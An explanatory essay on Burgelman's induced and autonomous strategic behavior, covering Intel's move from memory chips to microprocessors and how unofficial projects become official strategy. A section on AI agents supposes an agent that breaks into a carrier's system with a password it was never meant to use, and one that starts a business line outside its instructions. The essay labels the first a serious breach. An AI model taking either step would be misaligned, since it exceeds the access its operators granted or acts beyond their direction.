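# Induced and autonomous strategic behavior, and whether AI agents would originate strategy

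## What separates induced from autonomous strategic behavior?

Robert Burgelman of Stanford's business school introduced the categories of induced and autonomous strategic behavior in the early 1980s to classify the projects that shape a large company's strategy. An induced project follows from top management's announced strategy. An autonomous project starts outside that strategy, usually among people well below the top. Most autonomous projects come to nothing, but a few later win top management's backing, and the official strategy then grows to include something nobody at the top had planned.

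*Strategy processes and practices*, a review of the field by Burgelman, Floyd and colleagues (2018), names Burgelman, Joseph Bower and Henry Mintzberg among the founders of "strategy process" research, the study of how strategies come about. Most strategy research at the time examined which market positions are profitable.

### A finding that did not fit

The categories came out of a problem in Burgelman's doctoral research. The business historian Alfred Chandler had argued in 1962 that "structure follows strategy", meaning that top management decides where the company is going and then builds the organization it needs to get there. In the mid-to-late 1970s Burgelman, then at Columbia, studied how one large diversified firm created new businesses in-house. He reconstructed the histories of several ventures, some succeeding and some failing, and then followed them for almost a year, studying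 how the research managers and the business development managers worked together. The firm had a new venture division, a unit for turning research into businesses. If Chandler was right, the firm should have adopted a strategy of diversifying before it created the division.

In *Unplugged*, Burgelman (2015) recalls that people lower down had started ventures in several divisions before top management had put any diversification strategy into words. Top management created the new division at least in part to deal with these ventures, but still had no overall strategy.

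This case does not refute Chandler, because it covers only one firm and Burgelman qualifies his claim with "at least in part." But it does show that Chandler's sequence, in which structure follows strategy, is not the only possible one. Burgelman's (1983) *A Model of the Interaction of Strategic Behavior, Corporate Context* allows for both that sequence and its reverse. In the model, current strategy induces some of what people in the firm do, while other things they do, which Burgelman called autonomous, lead to changes in strategy. A single firm is enough to establish that autonomous behavior exists, but not to show how common it is or how often it changes a company's course.

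### The parts of the model

Burgelman calls the official strategy the "concept of corporate strategy". Managing Research Library, an online management lexicon that draws on his later work, defines it in the entry *induced strategy process* as top management's theory about the basis of the company's past and future successes. The theory covers what the company is good at, which markets it can win in, what it stands for and what it is trying to achieve. Managers base part of it on what has worked before and conclude that more of the same will work again, so an official strategy tends to favor continuation even when nobody intends it to.

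An induced initiative is a project that fits this theory and builds on it. Headquarters need not have ordered it. If a retailer's strategy is to open shops in small towns, and a regional manager proposes a shop in one such town, her proposal is an induced initiative even if nobody at headquarters had heard of the town.

In a small company, the founder can see whether people are doing what the strategy calls for. As the company grows, several levels of management act at once, each with its own information and ambitions, and people's actions follow the strategy less closely. Top management tries to keep the two aligned through what Burgelman calls the structural context. This includes the organization chart, planning and control systems, budget rules, measures and rewards, and softer elements such as recruitment, socialization and half-explicit principles of conduct. A budget form with no line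 for anything outside the core business is part of the structural context, and so is a bonus that depends only on sales of existing products.

Autonomous initiatives are projects by individuals or small groups that lie outside the official strategy when they begin. According to Managing Research Library's *autonomous strategy process*, they typically combine the company's skills in a new way that nobody yet regards as central to the firm. They are possible because people can use what they learned building one product to build another. When such a project appears, top management does not know whether it matters or whether the company could do it well. Burgelman calls its relation to the strategy "indeterminate." Managers then have to decide whether the project should become part of the official strategy, a step called strategic context determination. If so, top management ratifies a project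 it did not order, which Burgelman calls "retroactive rationalizing."

Burgelman sees induced and autonomous behavior as parts of an evolutionary process inside the firm, with variation, selection and retention. According to Managing Research Library's entry on the *evolutionary organization strategy framework*, projects of both kinds supply the variation. Selection determines which projects keep getting money and people. It works through the structural context for induced projects and through strategic context determination for autonomous ones. Retention is the official strategy, which holds what the company believes it has learned. Because induced projects vary only within the range the official strategy already allows, Burgelman describes the induced process as reducing variation and the autonomous process as increasing it.

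The lexicon compares the induced process to a genotype that passes unchanged from one generation to the next, and the autonomous process to mutation. Like most mutations, most autonomous initiatives disappear, because they cannot keep getting resources. The comparison is a bit misleading because mutations are random, whereas autonomous initiatives, although hard to predict, grow out of skills the company already has. A chemicals company might unexpectedly develop a coatings business, but it is unlikely to start an airline.

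Autonomous initiatives are not good in themselves. Burgelman's *Corporate Entrepreneurship and Strategic Management* (1983) argues that firms need both diversity, which comes mostly from autonomous initiatives at the operational level, and order, which comes from imposing a strategy. Autonomous projects can scatter a company's resources. They can also undermine a working competitive position without replacing it with one that is equally secure.

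### How to classify an initiative

Whether a project was induced or autonomous often becomes a matter of opinion years later, because people forget what the strategy was when the project began or confuse it with today's strategy. A project that top management has since adopted will then look as if it had been part of the plan all along.

Mirabeau, Maguire and Hardy (2018), in *Bridging practice and process research to study transient manifestations of strategy*, compare each project with the official strategy in force when it started. The researcher collects texts that top management produces regularly, such as strategic plans and annual reports, and extracts the categories management used in each period (markets, products, ways of competing). The researcher then uses lower-level records, such as activity reports, to list the projects people were running, with a start and an end for each.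 Finally, the researcher checks each project against every category in force when it started and records whether the project is consonant with that category, dissonant with it, or unrelated to it.

Projects consonant with a company's strategy are induced and the rest are autonomous, but researchers can draw the line more or less strictly. One rule counts a project as autonomous if it is consonant with none of the strategy's categories. A more conservative rule counts it only if it conflicts with at least one. Mirabeau and colleagues treat neither rule as better in general, and ask only that researchers be open about which they used. The choice matters because much of what goes on in a company neither fits the strategy nor contradicts it.

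For practical purposes the test comes down to three questions:

- Was the project within the official strategy on the day it began?
- Who started it?
- Was its place in the strategy undecided at the time?

The distinction depends mainly on whether the initiative began before or after the official strategy covered it. Who started the project is supporting evidence at best, because induced initiatives also come from below, and a chief executive can start a side project that the official strategy does not cover. When the strategy doesn't mention an initiative, it helps to ask whether top management still has to decide the initiative's place in the strategy. No strategic plan mentions repainting the warehouse, but that isn't an autonomous initiative in any interesting sense, because top management has nothing to decide about it.

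A hypothetical company makes refrigerated supermarket cabinets with built-in temperature sensors. One of its service engineers installs spare sensors in a hospital pharmacy so that the staff can monitor their vaccine fridges, and starts charging a monthly fee.

If the company's current plan lists hospitals as a market and monitoring as a service, the project is induced. Nobody sent the engineer to that pharmacy, but she could cite the plan to justify being there.

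If the plan instead commits the company to supermarkets and to selling cabinets, installing the same sensors in the same pharmacy is an autonomous initiative. The project conflicts with the plan on both market and product, so it counts as autonomous even under the conservative rule. A board that heard about it would not know whether it was a new business or a distraction. If the board adds hospital monitoring to the plan three years later, the next pharmacy installation will be induced. The original one stays autonomous because it is judged against the plan as it stood when she began.

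The case is harder to classify if management's plan commits the company to supermarkets but management also tells staff to spend some of their time looking for new uses for the sensors. Management asked for the search but not for hospitals, which it probably never considered. The pharmacy project is induced if the researcher's categories include "new uses for sensors", and autonomous if they include only markets and products. Either choice is defensible, but a researcher who switches between them can get the result he wants.

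### Emergent strategy, exploration and radical innovation

Emergent strategy is the closest of three ideas that are easily confused with autonomous initiative. Mintzberg's *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions" instead of as a plan, which lets researchers study what an organization's leaders intended separately from what the organization did. A strategy is deliberate if leaders intended it and the organization carried it out, and emergent if the pattern formed without their intending it or despite what they intended. Mintzberg and Waters (1985) treated the two as ends of a continuum, with several mixed types between them. The company that told its staff to look for new uses for sensors belongs in the middle, because its leaders set the boundaries and left the content to others. Mintzberg and Waters call this an umbrella strategy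 and describe it as "deliberately emergent".

An autonomous initiative is usually deliberate for the person who takes it. The engineer in the pharmacy knows what she is doing and why. The result, if it lasts, is emergent only from the company's point of view. Mirabeau (2009) makes this point in *From Autonomous Strategic Behaviour to Emergent Strategy*, a doctoral thesis on a telecommunications company, and retells an example from Mintzberg's research. At Canada's National Film Board, Norman McLaren deliberately pursued experimental film on his own. Other filmmakers eventually followed, and experimental film became the organization's main focus, though the Board had not intended this.

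"Autonomous" describes a single project at its start, while "emergent" describes a pattern that becomes visible only over time. Mirabeau and colleagues combine the two. In their scheme, an induced project that lasts becomes deliberate strategy, and one that does not is unrealized strategy. An autonomous project that lasts becomes emergent strategy, and one that does not is ephemeral. Mirabeau and colleagues suggest that how long a project must last should depend on the pace of the industry. They cite Mirabeau and Maguire's *From Autonomous Strategic Behavior to Emergent Strategy* (2013), which required signs of activity in at least four consecutive six-month periods at a telecommunications firm.

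Burgelman writes that emergent strategy "often" has its roots in autonomous action, while Mirabeau and colleagues make the stronger claim that autonomous behavior is a "necessary precursor" of it. Their claim seems to depend largely on their method, which applies the label "emergent" only to autonomous projects that lasted. Mintzberg and Waters also allow for strategies that people drift into by adjusting to one another, and for strategies that the environment imposes. Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market looks like an imposed strategy in Mirabeau's summary of Richard Pascale's 1984 account. The executives expected to sell large motorcycles and took more than eight months to try the small ones, which turned out to interest sporting goods shops. It is hard to find anyone inside the company who set out to start that strategy, so "often" is safer than "necessary."

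In 1991 James March distinguished exploration, an organization's search for new possibilities, from exploitation, its use of what it already knows. Exploration can be induced, as when a board tells a laboratory to investigate new materials. Burgelman also points out that the autonomous process goes beyond exploration, since it includes the later work of selecting the projects worth keeping, linking them to the strategy, and turning them into something the company can exploit.

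Radical innovation differs from autonomous initiative because a project's size and its novelty to the firm are separate matters. A new microprocessor cost the chipmaker Intel hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and required billions in manufacturing investment, but Burgelman classes it as incremental because Intel was doing more of what it knew it did well. Autonomous projects usually start small, and the company is not sure it can do them well. So a large budget is not evidence that a project was autonomous, and even a project with a tiny budget may be important.

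### What it would mean for an AI agent to originate strategy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a company's ordering software, with limited human direction at each step. Engineers often call such systems autonomous, meaning that they work without a person supervising them. Burgelman uses the word for initiatives that fall outside the official strategy, whether or not anyone supervises them. An agent that reorders stock all night with nobody watching is autonomous to an engineer, but everything it does is induced in Burgelman's sense. An agent that needs a manager's approval for every action might still propose and begin a line of business outside the official strategy, which Burgelman would call autonomous. "Unsupervised" is a clearer word for what engineers mean.

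An employee or AI agent originates an initiative by starting one that neither the instructions nor the company's official strategy called for. For an employee, the official strategy is usually the main thing to check. An agent also has written instructions, often detailed, and a project that follows from them is induced even if the company's strategic plan never mentions it. Telling whether an agent originated a project therefore first requires a record of its instructions and the official strategy as they stood before the agent began.

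Autonomous strategic behavior also requires a project. Mirabeau and colleagues define strategic projects as "bundles of purposeful activities with stated objectives", so a single odd purchase or a malfunction does not qualify. This definition lets a researcher look in an agent's logs for a stated objective and a series of actions toward it, without first settling whether an AI system has intentions in the way McLaren did.

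An autonomous initiative can begin with someone else's idea. Mirabeau's thesis finds three kinds of trigger for emergent strategy: an individual's vision, a group's shared ideas, and outsiders such as customers. An employee who takes up a customer's suggestion and commits resources to it has started an autonomous initiative, and it would be odd to hold an AI agent to a higher standard. A suggestion from the person who instructs the agent is harder to classify, because it is difficult to distinguish from an instruction.

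Going outside the strategy is also different from going outside the authorized scope, the set of actions the agent has permission to take. If the refrigeration company uses an agent to cut its shipping costs, and the agent gets into a carrier's computer system with a password it was never supposed to use, that is a serious breach. But the agent is still pursuing the company's goal of lower shipping costs, so it has not started a new strategy. If an agent with free use of a marketing budget begins advertising sensors to hospitals, it may have broken no rule, but it has started something outside the strategy.

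An agent can originate an initiative even if the initiative is soon dropped. It originates a *strategy* only if the project lasts long enough to form a pattern in what the company does, and the strategy becomes official only if top management ratifies it.

The awkward variant of the pharmacy example is a bigger problem with AI agents, because people often give them broad goals. An agent told to make money in any legal way can start almost any business without going beyond its instructions, so the test would class the business as induced, however inventive it was. A narrow instruction gives better evidence, because the agent could then start something the instruction doesn't cover.

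## Did initiatives from below really redirect firms?

An autonomous initiative, a project started outside the firm's strategy, redirects the firm only if the firm changes course because of it. Competitors or a new chief executive might have brought about the same change. Burgelman's venturing research was an early attempt to follow such projects closely, but management writers usually cite his later work on Intel. Intel started out making memory chips, gave them up in the mid-1980s and became the dominant supplier of microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs.

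### Ventures in one diversified firm

All the ventures in the doctoral study belonged to one firm, so differences in company culture or official strategy cannot easily explain why some succeeded and others failed. Burgelman also watched them for almost a year, which helps because people describe a project differently once they know how it ended.

Burgelman divides a venture's life into four stages: conceptualization, pre-venture, entrepreneurial and organizational. A venture begins as an idea in exploratory research and, if it gets through all four, ends as a business with several products. He found that success led to more success and failure to more failure, probably because early results affected how much backing a venture got later. If so, two equally good ideas could have very different outcomes, and how a venture turns out is a poor guide to the quality of its idea.

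The evidence on redirection is thinner. The ventures helped bring about the new venture division, so initiatives from below did change the firm's structure. But a year is too short to see whether they changed which businesses the firm was in, and Burgelman had no second firm to compare it with. He could also study only ideas that somebody had developed far enough for others to notice, so he would have missed any that a researcher dropped after a week.

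### How Intel came to have a microprocessor

Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968 to replace the magnetic cores in computer memories with silicon chips. Its main product became DRAM (dynamic random access memory), which holds the data a computer is working on. Andy Grove, who joined on the day of incorporation and became chief executive in 1987, recalls in his memoir *Only the Paranoid Survive* (quoted in Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment*) that even ten years into the business "Intel still stood for memories".

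The microprocessor began with an order from Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, for a set of custom chips. Burgelman, in a podcast interview that Metacast transcribed, says the order would have required about a dozen. Two Intel engineers, Ted Hoff and Federico Faggin, got the number down to four, one of which was in effect a small general-purpose computer. Intel had sold Busicom the rights to it for $60,000. Hoff then realized how many other things the chip could do, and Busicom, which was short of money, returned the rights in exchange for cheaper chips.

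The Busicom order was contract work, and cutting twelve chips to four was a clever way of filling it. The autonomous step came afterwards, when Hoff saw that Intel could sell a calculator part to many other kinds of customers, which was not something its strategy of replacing core memory called for.

Intel's leaders must have known about the microprocessor, since somebody had to agree terms with Busicom. They accepted it as a product early on, but for more than a decade they did not accept that it might be the company's main business. They saw its market as smaller and slower-growing than the market for memory, and the working conditions reflected this. Most of the memory developers had a new building in Oregon, while the microprocessor designers worked in a corner of a factory at a remote site.

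So top management in effect ratified the microprocessor twice, as a sideline in the early 1970s and as the strategy in 1985. Only the later decision changed Intel's official direction. *Intel's Fall From Grace*, by the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt, traces how the product developed in between. Intel's first processor came in 1971, an improved one that helped start the market for home computers followed in 1974, and the 8086 came in 1978. IBM adopted the 8086 design for the personal computer it launched in 1981, and the "x86" family of processors descends from that design.

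### The margin-per-wafer rule

Chipmakers print chips on silicon discs called wafers, and a factory can process only so many wafers in a month. When Intel had more orders than wafers, its managers gave priority to the product with the highest margin per wafer, which is the chips' sale price minus the cost of making them. Burgelman connects this rule with Intel's view of itself as a technology leader that ought to earn high margins, and with its practice of having business and finance managers share leadership.

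As a hypothetical example, suppose a wafer of memory chips sells for $2,000 and costs $1,200 to make, while a wafer of microprocessors sells for $3,500 and costs $1,500. The margins are $800 and $2,000, so microprocessors get the next available wafer as long as customers keep ordering them. If competitors then force memory prices down by a fifth, the margin on memory halves to $400, and the case for giving it wafers weakens further. The manager who allocates the wafers can make these decisions from prices and costs, without an opinion on whether Intel should be a memory company.

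Memory prices did fall. Fujitsu, Hitachi and other Japanese companies, with help from Japan's industry ministry, learned to make DRAMs that were interchangeable with Intel's, at better quality and lower prices. Grove recalled seeing a memo in which a Japanese competitor told its sales force to quote 10 percent below Intel's price, and another 10 percent below if Intel responded, until they won the order. As DRAM margins shrank, Intel's managers moved wafers to other products. *Fading Memories*, Burgelman's 1994 article comparing two of Intel's memory businesses with its microprocessor business, reports that the company shifted scarce manufacturing capacity to microprocessors before officially changing its strategy.

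The rule could do this only because chip factories could switch products. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, a simulation paper that analyzes Burgelman's theory, cites his remark that Intel could at first convert its plants "fairly easily" from DRAMs to other chips, and his admission that Intel may just have been lucky. A carmaker with a similar rule could not turn an engine plant into a battery plant by reallocating next month's production slots.

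The rule also worked only on products that already existed. A new product has no margin to compare until somebody has spent money developing it. The simulation paper makes the same point about financial criteria in general, that a new venture is unlikely to look attractive before it has had the resources to get started. Intel's managers could move wafers to microprocessors in 1980 because engineers had designed some during the 1970s.

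### A memory company that mostly sold other things

All the accounts agree that Intel's DRAM business collapsed, but they put its final market share anywhere from 1.3 to 4 percent. Rumelt puts the share at over 80 percent in the 1970s and 2 to 3 percent by 1984. A summary from Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996) also gives 2 to 3 percent, and Burgelman said 3 to 4 percent in the podcast. The textbook *Exploring Strategy*, by Johnson, Whittington and Scholes, has the share falling from 83 percent to 1.3 percent over ten years, while DRAM went from 90 percent of Intel's revenue to 5 percent.

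Japanese companies did beat Intel in DRAM, but Intel's market share also fell because lower prices reduced its margin on DRAM, which led it to allocate fewer wafers to DRAM and sell fewer chips. The market-share figures can't separate these causes, so they don't measure how badly the Japanese companies beat Intel.

Intel's revenue shifted away from memory well before its official strategy did. Burgelman remembers a graph that Grove showed at a conference in San Francisco in 1989, in which income from memory fell while income from "logic" products (those based on the microprocessor) rose, with the lines crossing in 1981. Burgelman (2005) writes in *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*, a teaching case set at the end of 1984, that DRAMs had by then played a minor role in Intel's product mix for five years.

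According to Burgelman, Intel kept spending as much on DRAM research as on microprocessor research even as it shifted wafer production away from DRAMs. The engineers' reason was that memory chips are simpler and easier to test, so Intel worked out each new generation of manufacturing technology on them before applying it to everything else. As a result, the people who were best at the company's most important skill were attached to a business that was disappearing.

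Many top managers still thought of Intel as a DRAM company. Burgelman and Grove later called a gap between a company's official strategy and what it actually does "strategic dissonance". Burgelman dates Intel's to 1981–1985.

### The decision to leave memory

A boom hid the problem in 1983 and early 1984, when customers were pleading for chips and profits from microprocessors covered the losses on memory. Orders dried up in mid-1984, and Intel's managers spent the next year arguing. Some wanted to build a huge memory factory and compete directly with the Japanese companies. Others wanted to develop a memory technology that competitors couldn't copy, or retreat to special-purpose chips.

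By Grove's account, in mid-1985 he asked Moore, then chairman and chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore replied at once that the new chief executive would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves.

Even after that, Grove's managers resisted for months. Many were convinced that Intel needed memory chips to develop its technology and that customers would desert a supplier without a full range of products. The head of the memory business could not accept the decision, so Grove moved him to another job. His replacement stopped research on new memory products but persuaded Grove to let the group finish the ones already in development, though both men knew Intel would never sell them.

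When Intel told its memory customers it was leaving the business, hardly any minded. Most had already found other suppliers, and some remarked on how long Intel had taken. Grove went to Oregon and told the memory developers that microprocessors were now the mainstream of the company. They took it better than he had expected. Intel's earnings fell to one cent a share in 1985 and it lost $173 million in 1986, and over this period it closed plants and laid off staff.

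### Redirection by rule and redirection by initiative

Between the late 1970s and 1984, most of Intel's manufacturing moved out of DRAM without anyone having to propose that Intel leave the business. Managers were allocating wafers by a rule that top management approved of because it protected margins. Management writers often retell Intel's history as a story about people lower down who saw the future before their bosses did. That fits Hoff in the early 1970s, but it fits the wafer allocation much less well.

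The margin rule belonged to the structural context, which is supposed to keep people in line with the official strategy, so a manager who followed it was doing induced work. But the result of that work contradicted the official strategy, which still centered on memory. According to the simulation paper, Burgelman recognized in his 1991 article that a firm allocating resources by financial criteria can respond to its market even while its stated strategy is out of date, and that the good results then give it time to update that strategy.

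Intel was therefore redirected partly by an initiative, which led it to sell a microprocessor, and partly by a rule, which shifted wafer production to microprocessors. *Fading Memories* credits middle-level managers with "strategic actions" that diverged from corporate strategy, and they surely did more than apply the rule, since somebody had to design the 8086 and sell it to IBM. But by 1978 the microprocessor was an established Intel product, and improving and selling an established product is arguably induced work too.

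Neither the rule nor the microprocessor would have been enough on its own. Without the microprocessor, the wafers would probably have gone to whichever other chip earned most, perhaps another kind of memory, and Intel would have stayed a memory company of a different sort. If there had been no rule, the microprocessor's designers would have had to compete for wafers with DRAM, the company's founding product, and they could easily have lost because the managers thought of DRAM as Intel's identity.

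But the rule cannot explain the last step. It decides which products get wafers when wafers are scarce, and after the middle of 1984 they weren't. When factories are idle, even the memory wafer that earns $400 in the example is worth making, because the alternative is to make nothing. The rule also did not govern the research budget. People with the authority to do so had to decide to end DRAM research, reassign the Oregon developers and tell customers, and the arguments of 1984 and 1985 show that they had alternatives. The working-paper version of *Fading Memories* describes top management as bringing the official strategy "back in line with strategic action", which is accurate about the timing but understates how much of a choice management had.

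*Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* uses a computer model of a firm resembling Intel to try to separate the causes. The model varies the firm's starting resources, the amount of uncommitted money it lets flow to experiments, and the form of its allocation rule. In the model, funding a new business too generously and too soon weakens the old business that pays for the experiments, while holding the money back means the new business takes longer to become profitable. Burgelman himself thought Intel would probably have done worse by leaving DRAM earlier. A simulation like this can show which combinations of causes could have produced Intel's path, but not which one did.

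### Rumelt's version

Rumelt explains the same events without any autonomous process. Japanese companies made better memory chips at lower prices, Intel's share collapsed, and its top management decided to leave the memory business, which was easier because microprocessors were profitable and growing. Rumelt doesn't dispute the facts Burgelman relies on, but he disagrees about which of them caused the exit.

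The date of the revenue crossover supports Burgelman. When Grove and Moore had their conversation in 1985, the business they chose had been bringing in more money than memory for about four years, so they were mainly deciding to give up memory rather than to enter a new business. Rumelt's account of the exit seems closer to the truth, though, because he shows that it was less inevitable than it looks.

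He argues that Grove judged DRAM on its fully allocated costs, which include a share of company overheads such as administration, although DRAM's revenue covered its direct costs in most years. A memory wafer that earns $400 over its direct costs shows a loss of $300 if accountants assign it $700 of overhead. Most of that overhead remains after the product is dropped, and other products then have to cover it. Intel's overhead was large. In its 1986 annual report, Intel admitted that it had a structure suited to a company with $2 to $3 billion in sales, when it was becoming one of $1 to $1.5 billion.

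Some engineers at Intel proposed a different solution, a lean new plant that would cost about $100 million and make the next generation of DRAMs to the best standards in the world. Rumelt thinks it would not have made much money but would have kept Intel at the forefront of efficient manufacturing. Intel didn't build it. This proposal also came from below, and it fit the official strategy of the time. So employees were pushing in both directions, and one reason the microprocessor looks like the choice of the lower ranks is that it prevailed over DRAMs.

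Top management also took several of the steps that made microprocessors so profitable. IBM had required Intel to license its processor designs to competitors such as AMD. When the licensees refused to share the cost of developing new generations, Grove stopped licensing, beginning with the 386 processor. He had no guarantee that customers would accept a single supplier. When IBM objected, Grove took the chip to IBM's rival Compaq, and IBM then accepted the change.

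Intel also had to improve its factories. Burgelman describes the early Intel as excellent at designing chips and shrinking their features but mediocre at producing them in volume. A sole supplier had to do better, and Craig Barrett, who later succeeded Grove, insisted that every Intel factory do everything the same way. In the 1990s and early 2000s Intel earned gross margins of 50 to 60 percent, while most chipmakers earned between 3 and 22 percent. Those margins required Grove's licensing policy and Barrett's factories as well as an engineer's idea from the early 1970s.

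### Initiatives that won resources and faded

The microprocessor looks less typical beside the i860, a processor that Intel announced in March 1989. Its chief architect, Leslie Kohn, was nicknamed "Mr. RISC", after a style of processor that uses a small set of simple instructions. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel's secret is out* (1989) reports that his secret team started almost from scratch and did not have to keep the chip compatible with the x86 family. Intel's position in personal computers rested on that compatibility, so a chip without it departed from the company's strategy. It is less clear whose idea the departure was. The magazine calls the project both "one man's crusade" and a revolution that the company planned, and by 1989 both may have been true.

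The project got people, money and a place in Intel's newest manufacturing process. At the last minute Intel also began promoting the chip as the main processor for Unix computers, as well as an accelerator for heavy calculation. A trade reviewer thought it would do well in 3D graphics but was much less sure about broader uses. By October of the same year, Kohn and other team members were rumored to have resigned, and Kohn eventually went to work on processors at Sun. Intel kept x86 at the center of its strategy. An unofficial project can evidently get a budget, a team and a public launch without changing the official strategy.

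Backing from the top did not guarantee success either. Grove put Pat Gelsinger, one of Intel's leading chip designers, in charge of a move into videoconferencing and told him to attack that market the way Intel had attacked the one for PC processors. Grove later told Burgelman's students that the effort had cost $750 million and hadn't worked. Burgelman blames the product's dependence on fast digital telephone lines, which were controlled by telecommunications companies. Intel didn't have the power over those companies that it had over PC makers. Intel also spent about $10 billion on mobile communications and gained almost nothing from it.

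Rumelt reports that Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, turned down Apple's request to make the iPhone's processor, and he links the refusal to Intel's strict profitability standards for new business. Burgelman has heard that the finance staff misestimated the return, although he hasn't seen the calculations. He thinks they worried that cheap phone chips would lower Intel's average margin and its share price.

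If that is right, the preference for high margins that took Intel out of memory also kept it out of phones. In 1980 microprocessors earned more per wafer than memory chips, but 25 years later phone chips would have earned less than Intel's existing processors. A margin rule favors whichever business earns more today, and Intel was lucky that in the 1980s this business also had better long-term prospects.

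### How far the Intel case generalizes

*Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* (Burgelman, 1991) makes the general claim that successful changes of direction are likely to have been preceded by experiments in the autonomous process. This may well be true, but it is easily mistaken for the claim that such experiments make a successful change likely.

Suppose a hundred firms' main market is collapsing. Ten find a new direction, and all ten had autonomous projects beforehand. If the other ninety had just as many projects per firm, the projects made no difference, even though they preceded every success. Testing this would require studying the ninety, but researchers rarely follow failed firms for a decade.

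Burgelman did compare Intel with companies in trouble. Stanford University News Service's *Balancing tradition with innovation main task for managers*, from the early 1990s, reports his suggestion that Sears and IBM may have suffered from relying only on direction from the top, while companies like Intel also used ideas from below. Everyone already knew which companies were thriving, and it is easy to find more bottom-up initiative in a company that is doing well.

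The comparison also looks weaker now. Burgelman now describes Grove's years as chief executive as a period of extreme focus, in which Grove pointed everybody in the same direction and new initiatives struggled to find a place in the strategy. By 2024 Intel was the company in trouble, losing $16.6 billion in a single quarter. Rumelt blames the coherence of the PC strategy, and Burgelman had been making a related argument since at least 2006, when he told a Paris seminar that dominance brings dependence.

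Another difficulty is that much of the evidence comes from people looking back. Burgelman's *Strategy Is Destiny* draws on twelve years of research inside Intel, but he began in 1988, three years after the company's exit from DRAM. He could watch later ventures as they happened, whereas he had to reconstruct that exit and the microprocessor's origins. Grove was his main subject, co-teacher and co-author. Accounts also differ in small details. In Rumelt's version Grove discusses the exit with Noyce, and in Grove's memoir he discusses it with Moore.

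The parts of the case that rest on sales and market-share figures are the most secure, because they don't depend on anyone's recollections. Claims about what people thought at the time are shakier, although Grove's own testimony is not especially flattering to him. In his memoir, he wonders whether he wrote a management book in 1983 partly to avoid facing the problem with Intel's memory-chip business.

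Burgelman's evidence is stronger because he built his model on the venturing research and published it before he studied Intel, so Intel was a second case and not the source of the theory. He recalls that when he saw Grove's graph of the two revenue lines, he thought it fitted the model perfectly. The fit is encouraging but calls for caution, because researchers tend to write up the cases that fit.

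### How often autonomous initiatives fail

In *Entre dirigisme et décentralisation*, the record of that Paris seminar, Burgelman (2006) compares autonomous initiatives, most of which lead to nothing, to balloons that a child asks an adult to blow up. Some never inflate however hard the adult blows, some inflate and then burst, and a few keep getting bigger. The comparison illustrates the possible outcomes well, but it doesn't measure how often each occurs.

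The nearest thing to a count is Mirabeau's thesis. He followed the customer support organization of a telecommunications company from 1997 to 2006 and traced seven autonomous projects in detail. Five became emergent strategy:

- a project to make products easier to support
- an automated tool for tracking the equipment customers had installed
- a system of real-time performance data
- a multilingual call center
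- a "follow the sun" scheme, in which support work passes between time zones

The other two, a customer advocacy program and a plan to move support for optical equipment to India, proved ephemeral.

Mirabeau's ratio of five successes in seven reflects how he chose his cases and doesn't measure the odds facing a new project. He wanted to explain how emergent strategy forms, so he needed projects that had lasted, plus a few that hadn't for contrast. He also needed enough documents to reconstruct each one, and a project abandoned after a month leaves very few.

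Mirabeau and Maguire's test of a lasting project is also short, requiring only four six-month periods of activity. Mirabeau judged the performance-data project against the strategy of late 2004, and his study ends in 2006, so he could observe it for at most five such periods. The project could have passed the test and still disappeared in 2007.

The projects' small scale is a further reason for caution. They changed how a support organization did its job, which matters because most strategy in most companies is probably of this kind, but none of them moved the company from one business to another. A researcher who counts the multilingual call center and the microprocessor as one success each will learn little about how often firms change direction from below.

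To get a usable failure rate for projects outside the official strategy, researchers would have to list each project on the day it started, including those that died within weeks, and follow them all for several years. The method that Mirabeau and his colleagues use could produce such a list for one company. Testing Burgelman's general claim would require doing the same in many companies at once, chosen before anyone knew which companies would survive.

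## How does an unofficial initiative become official strategy?

Managers at several levels turn an autonomous initiative into official strategy, and they do most of this work before top management decides anything. Burgelman identified their roles by studying six projects at the diversified firm in his doctoral study, where he interviewed 61 employees. He started with a model by Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School, who had studied how diversified companies decide on large investments. In Bower's model, specialists near the bottom of the company define a project, and a manager above them backs it for funding. Top management influences both steps through budgets, measures and rewards.

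Burgelman (2015) recalls in *My Own Book Review* that he could not fit the ventures he was studying into this model. As he explained to Chowdary (2007) in *Interview with Robert A Burgelman on Corporate Entrepreneurship*, the investments Bower studied had to fit the existing strategy, whereas the ventures required the strategy to change. He therefore added strategic context determination, in which managers work out whether to change the strategy to include the venture. In 2007 he still thought this was the least understood part of the process.

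### Finding a use and championing a product

A venture begins when someone connects a technology to a need. Burgelman divides this into technical linking, which combines pieces of knowledge to solve a technical problem, and need linking, which matches the solution to an unmet customer need. The refrigeration engineer who put spare sensors in a hospital pharmacy did both in one visit. A chemist might instead develop a new plastic in a year and then spend five more looking for a customer who needs it.

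The next step is product championing, which turns the idea into a project with people and money. The budget has no line for the project, so its champion uses slack time in the workshop, persuades a colleague to build a better version, and finds a customer willing to try it. Even a tiny monthly fee from the pharmacy helps her more than a well-written proposal because it shows that somebody will pay.

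One venture at the firm Burgelman calls Gamma Corporation made medical equipment. *Medical Equipment (A)* (Burgelman, 1983), a teaching case set in January 1977, gives the venture's 1970 sales as $700,000. Someone had evidently found a product that customers would buy by then, but that amount would have been barely noticeable in the accounts of a large diversified company.

### Forcing early growth

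Once a product sells, the venture manager concentrates on making it grow as fast as possible, which Burgelman calls strategic forcing. Executives two levels up can all understand sales figures, even if they don't understand the technology.

Profit might be a better measure, but it usually comes too late. Burgelman's 1984 article *Managing the Internal Corporate Venturing Process*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports Ralph Biggadike's finding that ventures take about eight years on average to become profitable, and ten to twelve to match the returns of the firm's mainstream businesses. It also cites his view that ventures must gain a large market share quickly to survive, even at the expense of early profits. An executive who judged ventures on their profits in year three would close nearly all of them, including ones that would have succeeded.

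Gamma's medical equipment sales almost doubled every year, on average, for six years, reaching $37 million in 1976. Dr. Sherwood, the venture's entrepreneurial manager, had achieved the kind of growth that executives notice, but it had also caused serious problems. Daniel Burns, the director of Gamma's New Venture Division, recalled telling him that "the Corporation doesn't understand you" and that he had to involve it more in the business.

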